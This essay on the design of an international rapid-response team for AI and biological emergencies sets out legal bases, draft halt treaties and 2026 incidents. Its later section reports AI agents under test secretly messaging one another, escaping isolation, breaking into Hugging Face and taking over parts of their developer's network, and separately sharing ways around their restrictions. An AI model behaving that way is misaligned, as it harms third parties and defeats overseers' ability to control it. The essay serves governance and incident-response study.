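# A Global Response Team for AI and Biological Incidents: Mandate, Legitimacy and Precedent

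## What a Global Response Team would be and what it could be sent to stop

A Global Response Team would be a standing international team with authority to intervene in a dangerous AI or biological project. Its staff, equipment and legal authority would be in place before an emergency. It could enter the site, investigate, contain the danger and, if necessary, shut the project down. No body with these powers exists for either field. No published proposal appears to use the name, so it refers here to a type of body rather than a particular plan.

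The team's mandate is the written authority that sets out what it may do, where, when and on whose order. Its trigger is the event or finding that somebody must establish before the team may act. The host state is the country where the team operates.

The nearest recent proposal is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for "emergency intervention and joint response mechanisms" through which countries would together suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt dangerous deployments. It does not involve sending a team to the site of an incident. Other plans are national. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, wants governments to give AI safety institutes (state bodies that test advanced models) formal crisis-response mandates with trigger conditions set beforehand. China's national emergency plan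 of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). The existing institutes are poorly placed to enter a data centre without its operator's consent, because their influence depends on political backing and the cooperation of industry (*Signals in the Noise*, 2026).

*Mapping stakeholders and policies in response to deliberate biological events* (Katz, Graeden and colleagues, 2018) identified 52 stakeholders, from governments and UN agencies to charities, that would respond to a deliberately caused outbreak under 56 policies. It found none with a mandate to lead the whole response. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a central role in health but a very limited one in security. During the 1991 Gulf War, the UN had a team of Swiss volunteers and international specialists ready, on the Secretary-General's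 orders, to fly within 24 hours to the site of a reported chemical or biological attack on civilians. The team never deployed. It would have assessed the danger to civilians and coordinated relief, but it had no power over whoever held the weapons.

### Two kinds of target

The team might have to deal with a training run, the long computation in a large data centre that produces a new model. It might also have to deal with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run. A third possibility is an AI system acting outside its operator's control, as AI agents under test at OpenAI did in mid-2026 when they broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for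 a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines the term more strictly, requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the stricter definition because it singles out catastrophic cases. That definition would be a bad trigger for sending the team, because the team would arrive when it could do the least.

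A biological project may be a laboratory accident, a concealed weapons programme or a release. An accident may happen in a lawful laboratory whose staff have good reason to want help but whose government may have reasons to keep quiet. A weapons programme is illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, but the treaty has no secretariat capable of investigating one. After a release, the team faces mainly an outbreak rather than a project, and works alongside doctors, police and perhaps soldiers. Katz and colleagues note that establishing whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate can be a very large task in itself. A parallel criminal investigation can keep medical responders out and delay data sharing.

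The first difference between the two, for anyone trying to intervene, is location. Pathogens are kept in a building, even if a secret one, and a big training run takes place at a conspicuous site. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The paper concludes that US authorities could not stop a rogue system both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. They would have to find the hardware and overcome backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. A foreign team will not find this easier than a government acting at home.

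AI incidents can also spread faster than biological ones. An outbreak spreads at the pace of infection and travel, which usually gives a team on the ground days or weeks to help. Software can reach another continent before anyone has organized a response. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could move faster than people can make decisions, in which case a team that has to travel could only help with the aftermath.

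Pathogens and AI models can both multiply, but in different ways. A pathogen in a freezer does not spread, so a team that seizes every sample removes most of the immediate danger, although the scientists keep their knowledge. A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and seizing one copy does not rule out others. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A team that lifts containment before completing neutralisation faces the original threat again, perhaps with dormant copies on other machines. Self-replication is not always catastrophic, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

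The team would also have to work out whom to approach. A weapons programme normally belongs to a state, and a laboratory to a ministry, a university or a company. Frontier AI mostly belongs to companies, often several at once. Colgan and colleagues imagine a dangerous agent built on one firm's licensed model, altered by a second firm and running on capacity leased in a shared data centre. The original developer cannot switch it off. They set out six escalating ways to stop such a system: monitoring it, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, cutting its network links, and finally cutting grid power. Private companies control most of the systems involved. International law applies mainly to states, so the team would need either a host government willing to pass on its orders or national laws that oblige companies to obey it directly.

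### Five levels of power

What the team may do matters more than what it is called. Its possible powers, in rising order, are these:

1. Give help on request. WHO specialists join a health ministry's outbreak response because the ministry has asked for them.
2. Inspect. Officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit a nuclear plant to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons.
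3. Order a halt. The team tells a company to stop a training run, and the company has a legal duty to comply.
4. Take control of a site or material. In 2014 foreign ships carried Syria's declared chemical weapons out of the country for destruction.
5. Destroy it by force. Aircraft bomb a laboratory or data centre whose government has refused to let anybody in.

The scale measures how much the team intrudes on the host state and the owner, not how bad the emergency is. A terrible accident in a cooperative country may require only help on request, while stopping a small concealed laboratory in a hostile country may require force. The largest practical step is from ordering a halt to taking control. Up to and including an order to halt, the team depends on someone else to give it access or carry out the shutdown. To take control, it needs people who can hold a building.

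The more power a team has, the better the trigger for using it must be. A government can accept help on a hunch, but bombing a data centre on a hunch would be a crime or start a war. Such triggers barely exist for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Draft treaties such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would fill part of the gap by having states agree beforehand to halt dangerous advances.

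### The law on entering another country

The Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty, binds nearly every state. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. States also owe one another a duty of non-intervention under customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from their consistent practice. A foreign team that enters a laboratory without permission therefore breaks the law unless an exception applies.

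Self-defence is one exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. A deliberate biological attack by another government could qualify as an armed attack, but a leak from a careless laboratory, or an AI system that nobody is directing, is hard to describe as one. Some governments claim a right to strike first against an imminent attack, but that claim is contested, and it would have to be stretched a long way to cover a training run that might produce something dangerous.

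The other legal basis is Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), it can call for provisional measures to stop matters getting worse (Article 40), impose measures short of force (Article 41) or authorise military action (Article 42). The non-military measures include interrupting a country's communications, and the wording is broad enough to cover its internet links. Members must carry out the Council's decisions under Article 25, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations override those under any other treaty. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies under Article 29. It could therefore, in principle, create a Global Response Team, send it into a country that objected, and give it any of the five powers.

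Getting the Security Council to decide would be difficult. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement action under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so the countries where an AI team would most likely have to go could veto its deployment. In the General Assembly, every member has a vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only recommend action.

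The Security Council judges whether an AI emergency counts as a threat to the peace. In September 2026 it heard the heads of AI laboratories on loss of control, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Two days earlier, the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, had suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Its fuller brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reasons that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. None of this amounts to an Article 39 finding, and the panel's brief makes no recommendations.

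### Consent, immunity and legitimacy

Most international teams avoid these obstacles by getting the host state's consent to their presence. A state may consent in advance by joining a treaty that allows inspections, including challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects of a violation. It may also consent case by case, as when a health ministry asks for help, or under threat of sanctions or bombing if it refuses. Treaty consent is the most useful to a team that must act quickly, because the state has already agreed to entry. However, it binds only the states that joined, and many treaties let them leave. Lawyers also dispute whether a state that agreed in advance to the use of force on its territory can withdraw its consent when the troops arrive.

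Immunity protects an international organisation and its staff from suit or prosecution in national courts. Article 105 of the Charter grants the UN and its officials the immunities they need to do their work. The convention on privileges and immunities that the United Nations (1946) adopted also shields the organisation's property and assets from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives the protection. There is a sound reason for immunity, since a host government could otherwise have inspectors arrested as soon as they found something. But immunity would also prevent a company from suing the UN in a national court if the team wrecked its data centre by mistake. A team outside the UN would have no immunity until states granted it by treaty.

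Legitimacy is the right to be obeyed or supported, and legality is only part of it, because a lawful intervention can still be widely resented. Legal legitimacy is authority under law, such as a Security Council resolution or a treaty. Sociological legitimacy is acceptance by those affected, including the host government, the laboratory's staff and nearby residents. Moral legitimacy depends on whether good reasons justify the action, regardless of whether it is lawful or accepted. An action can have one kind of legitimacy without another. For example, a neighbouring state that seized a leaking laboratory without authority might save many lives but violate the UN Charter. A team also needs acceptance for practical reasons, because staff who regard it as an occupying force will obstruct its work, for instance by hiding the keys to the freezers.

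### Six questions for every precedent

Nobody can observe a Global Response Team at work, so the evidence has to come from bodies that have held some of its powers. Six questions make those cases comparable:

1. Who authorised the action? It may have been the Security Council, a treaty body, the head of an international organisation or the host state alone.
2. What triggered it? A confirmed finding, a suspicion and a polite request are very different grounds for sending people in.
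3. What powers did the team have? The written mandate and what the team could do on the ground are often far apart.
4. Did the host state consent, and was the consent given in advance, case by case or under threat?
5. How fast did it happen? The clock starts at the first warning, and the time spent arguing about authority counts.
6. What resulted? A team may reach the site and find nothing, or remove the danger and leave behind a government determined never to admit inspectors again.

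## Proposed treaties that would let an international body halt AI development

The most detailed plan for halting AI development by international agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would wipe out humanity. Its draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track the world's AI chips and act against anyone who broke the rules. The articles include nearly every power a Global Response Team could use, but they do not create such a team. An international body would carry out inspections and order pauses, while seizure and bombing would be left to individual governments.

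The draft treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, so the draft relies on a quantity that is easier to measure.

### Computing thresholds as a trigger

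The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step in a training run. The draft sets these limits:

- A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance and takes place under monitoring.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

The ban starts slightly below the amount of computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because too high a limit could be fatal.

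A hardware rule backs up these limits. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

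A numerical limit has clear advantages over a judgement about danger as a trigger, because governments can agree on it before an emergency and inspectors can check it against the available chips and time without deciding what the finished model might do. The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Under Article II, AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence regardless of intent, so a company that exceeded the cap through bad bookkeeping would fall into the same legal category as one that did it on purpose.

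The thresholds apply only to training, so they give no grounds for acting against a stolen copy of a model or an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026. A team with only this trigger could stop a dangerous model from being trained but would have no mandate to act once the model had escaped.

### Who decides, and who may act

An Executive Council governs the coalition. Its initial members are the United States and China, which must both agree to any positive decision, and it can add others later. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body sets standards and coordinates monitoring under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General may change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.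 Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small membership on the grounds that it reflects who holds power in AI and keeps the agreement quick to amend.

The draft distributes the five levels of power like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | Outside helpers whom the draft does not specify | A government wants assistance in finding its own chips |
| Inspection | The technical body, working with US and Chinese inspectors | Routine at declared sites; elsewhere, credible information and the consent of the whole Council |
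| Order to halt | The technical body | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour in a monitored run, or chips whose use nobody can verify |
| Control of a site or material | The Council can demand hardware; any member state may seize it | For the Council, a finding of violation; for a state, credible evidence of work towards superintelligence |
| Destruction by force | Any member state | The same credible evidence, as a last resort |

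For a monitored run, the government must first supply the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run in writing. If monitoring later finds something "worrisome", a term the draft does not define, the technical body can order a pause in that run or a whole class of runs. Some discretion is unavoidable because monitoring is meant to catch surprises, but a company would have little idea what might stop its work.

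Governments would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites, and would have to update the register of chips every 90 days. One suggested standard is that a verification team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and eventually on-chip devices that would let the Council disable the chips remotely. The commentary also raises the possibility of the United States and China installing kill switches in each other's clusters, which would stop a dangerous training run far faster than sending a team by plane.

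A challenge inspection gives the host state 24 hours to open a suspected site. Officials may watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the inspected and the requesting government must approve the inspectors. A day is short by diplomatic standards but long enough to delete files. The bigger defect is that the Council must approve inspections unanimously, so China and the United States can each block inspections on their own territory. Both would continue their own intelligence efforts, but satellites cannot show what is inside a building.

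When one member suspects another of a violation, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

Article XII lets any member state act without waiting for that recommendation if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in breach of the agreement. Outside an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacking state must publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop. The agreement's own Council reviews the action only afterwards,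 and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. Article XII also covers countries outside the agreement, which have made no such promise. In effect, it warns them that members may bomb their data centres. The legal basis is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, in its contested pre-emptive form. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and either surrender its larger clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains open to attack if it resumes the work.

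### The book's version

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the book's website, has the same training limits, the same 16-chip rule and almost the same article on force, but very different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency would monitor and inspect with its own officials, and all members would contribute to its budget.

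The agency's council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority can order a challenge inspection and nobody has a veto, so eight members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection. A training run may go ahead if the agency has not replied to the application within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

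This is much closer to a Global Response Team, because the suspected state cannot vote down the inspection. The United States and China also have more reason to refuse it. The inspected government must still approve the individual inspectors, and a determined government could keep objecting to them until the evidence was gone. Like the later paper, the If Anyone Builds It draft lets each state judge for itself whether to use force, and the council reviews the result.

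### Weaker and different designs

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would give each government the power to order a halt, but only on its own territory. It would ban training runs above the same 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Each government would have to prepare an emergency response plan and test it regularly. The plan must show that the government can quickly detect and stop a training run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards. It must also cover the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by cutting off customers' online access to it.

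Miotti's international measures are mostly promises. States would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, set up a hotline between leaders, and negotiate both a protocol for independent investigators and an agency to enforce the treaty. A government could sign and still be negotiating over the agency years later. The compulsory drills, which have no equivalent in the MIRI articles, are a good idea because a shutdown procedure that nobody has practised is likely to fail when it is needed.

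Other designs would use access to chips as leverage. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. The agency would carry out inspections, and the countries that control the chips would put pressure on violators. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would instead prohibit any AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. A council would make political decisions, and an agency would monitor compliance. This avoids the arbitrariness of a FLOP count, but the parties would have to argue about what "extreme" means in every case.

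The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, launched in Geneva in July 2026, starts from existing practice. GCSP's launch notice, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), describes a shift from asking what states should do to asking what they already do. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists the United States, China, the European Union and India among the powers whose approaches increasingly complement one another. The risks they share include offensive cyber capabilities and AI-enabled biological and chemical threats.

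*The Essential Convergence* (2026), the Strategic Foresight Group report behind the compact, covers existing measures including testing before release, reporting duties and incident response. National regulators apply these measures to companies under their jurisdiction when triggers in their own rules are met. The measures could give an international team useful contacts and perhaps invitations to help, but no right to enter or halt anything.

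In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. Audits normally run on a schedule, without needing an emergency to trigger them, and can give each government confidence that the other is keeping its word. But these are powers of inspection, so someone other than the auditor would have to stop a violation.

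### What the drafts leave out

The MIRI draft names seven divisions for its technical body, from chip tracking to legal affairs, and none of them handles emergencies. It provides for lists of approved inspectors, who might confirm that a forbidden run was under way. It does not specify who would secure the building, who would know how to shut down an unfamiliar system safely, or who would command them. If a member state took a Protective Action, its own soldiers or hackers would presumably carry it out, and the other members would have to trust one government's account of what it found.

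Entry to private data centres is another gap, because the duty to open a suspected site falls on the host state, not the owner. Scher and colleagues point to US laws that apply the chemical weapons treaty to private firms, and to the government inspectors permanently stationed at US nuclear power plants. These precedents show that a state can pass the duty on to companies. But the articles don't cover warrants, owners who refuse entry, or other customers whose data sits on the same machines, so the host state would spend the 24 hours seeking a judge's approval.

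Copied weights get even less attention. For models whose weights are already public, the proposed treaty limits only further training, on the assumption that people will keep using them. Inspectors at a monitored run may not take away data or storage devices, which protects trade secrets but also prevents them from removing a dangerous model. No article sets out how to find or delete copies elsewhere, and a cluster below the 16-chip limit can run many existing models without monitoring. Miotti would ban even possessing a model above the cap, but cutting off a company's online service does not remove copies from other people's computers.

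It is unclear who, if anyone, would compensate owners harmed by a mistaken enforcement action. The MIRI commentary mentions the US Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes for public use. That might cover an American company whose chips the US government moved into a monitored facility. It is a poor guide to a pause that an international official ordered by mistake, and it would not help the owner of a foreign data centre that an ally bombed on bad intelligence. If the Council decides that a Protective Action was unjustified, it can impose monitoring or call for sanctions on the state responsible, but the draft has no compensation fund and no court where the owner could bring a claim.

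### Objections and the authors' replies

Many doubts about these drafts concern verification. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and say that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, yet their rule starts at 16 chips. They reply that, besides satellites, governments would have mandatory reports from chip owners, manufacturers' sales records, and whistleblowers, who would get protection and asylum. New chips also come from a very narrow supply chain, in which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips.

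That is fairly convincing for a government searching its own country in good faith, but much less so for one hiding chips from a rival. The paper acknowledges this and relies in that case on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which the United States and China could each block.

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Secure controls on the chips themselves need perhaps two to five more years of development, and until then either inspectors must remain on site or the chips must be switched off. It is also easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as AI research. In August 2025 the paper judged existing models too weak for this to matter much, but models have improved a great deal since. The paper accepts that once a model can substantially automate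 AI development, controls must cover running models as well as training them, using more invasive measures.

Another objection is that any threshold goes out of date. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and somebody could train it in a week on unmonitored chips. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Miotti proposes that governments review the limits every year.

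Scher and colleagues go further and would ban research that makes training more efficient, though they describe such a ban as "normally a bad idea". This is consistent, but verifying it would require monitoring people rather than buildings. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that they could be interviewed and their workplaces tracked, but concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. The ban would also face constitutional problems in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

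A halt could also lock in the current leaders' advantage. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their owners could keep running them while newcomers could not train an equivalent. The two countries furthest ahead would hold the vetoes. The bargain is unequal even between those two. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten restrictions to get a mutual deal. Scher and colleagues answer that the Council can grow, that members keep access to chips and existing AI, and that the draft gives up the American lead. This addresses only part of the complaint, because a country outside the Council would still need two others to agree before the rules could change.

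The proposal's reply to the related worry about authoritarian abuse is that, without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That outcome may well be worse, but chip registers and the surveillance of researchers could still do harm, and the proposal itself includes limits on the new powers.

It is doubtful that great powers would accept such treaties. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an idea from the early nuclear era, an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) objects that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and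 distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist today. They sketch a gradual route that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration and limited disclosures, followed by notification of large training runs and then tests of the verification methods. The full agreement enters into force only in the fourth stage, so a team that relied on it for authority would have none until then.

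## The AI incidents of 2026 and the authorities that handled them

No treaty of this kind was in force in 2026, so whoever already controlled the computers, or the companies that owned them, handled that year's AI emergencies. In June a US government order took two leading AI models offline worldwide. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Company engineers and US officials made the decisions, and no international body took part in either case until it was over.

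### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were AI models working through tasks with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and, in the hacking tests at the centre of the incident, off the internet. It had also turned off some safeguards in those tests to measure the models' full ability. The agents could use an internal store of software packages, where they learned to leave each other messages and through which they eventually reached the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards gives this sequence:

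| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | On-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed some routes and restarted the tests |
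| 8–13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI did not |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research network | An alert came at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

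The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. That is less than the 24 hours that MIRI's draft treaty would give a host state to admit inspectors for a challenge inspection.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack, using its own AI-based monitoring. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. Any response team would need to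 have a suitable model ready before an incident.

Only OpenAI could order the tests to stop. It had a reason to stop them on 27 June, 22 days before it did, and another on 5 July, when investigators found that the agents had administrator-level control of the store. The staff on duty apparently saw a security problem with one piece of software, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing triggers graded by severity and clarifying who may pause or end a test.

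The delay on 19 July was shorter but still harmful. Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. They solved one of the hacking exercises three minutes before responders began shutting the tests down. Five and a half hours is long enough for software to do a lot of damage, though it isn't slow for a Sunday, particularly when the alert showed only some unusual activity and no link to Hugging Face.

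Stopping the tests did not shut down every model. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it then found another version still running and closed it on 29 July. Even with full access to its own machines, OpenAI took ten days to find them all.

Other countries do not seem to have received any formal warning. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face, as well as the maker of the package store and other affected companies, but mentions no contact with a government. Foreign officials could have read Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, which did not name a culprit, or OpenAI's, published five days later.

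Outside scrutiny came later, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt's (2026) summary notes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used the message system. That period included the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the events of 19 July. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. State laws in the US require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep.

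The UN's scientific panel on AI published the first international analysis on 21 September, two months after the tests stopped. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarises the analysis, which was the panel's first thematic brief. The panel concluded that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better firewalls would not be enough to contain such agents.

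Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, notes that the full transcripts remain sealed and that the METR and Redwood investigators relied partly on automated tools, which may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Only about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion. Simon also describes an earlier case, beginning in May, in which OpenAI agents with read-only internet access found a way to write to a dormant German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Outsiders reconstructed what had happened but could not determine whether the agents were in training or being tested.

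### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June case began when Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model.

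Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company turned the models off for everyone because restricting use by nationality alone was difficult, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it did so within about seven hours of receiving the letter.

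That is very fast for a worldwide shutdown. It was possible because a single company controlled the servers through which customers reached the models, and that company obeyed.

The government's legal authority was much weaker than its practical power. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. It is unsettled whether those rules cover a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

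The ban made no exception for citizens of allied countries, and it is unclear whether Washington warned their governments. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security noted that the government did not publish it. Its contents became public through the press four days later. A foreign ministry would have had little information for judging whether the models were dangerous.

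On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, and public access to Fable 5 began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Writing in late July, Rasser still could not establish the technical details of Amazon's claim or whether anyone independent had checked it.

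The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used, and some observers would call the June order retaliation. Rasser's argument does not depend on whether it was. He argues that even a sound technical case needs a process for testing the evidence and a remedy short of turning everything off. He wants Congress to create a security review agency whose findings allies could recognise. To the objection that industry would capture such an agency, he replies that an unverified corporate claim already decided what the government did in June. That seems right, although an agency under the same president could still yield to the same pressure.

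### OpenAI's halt system and the European Commission

OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

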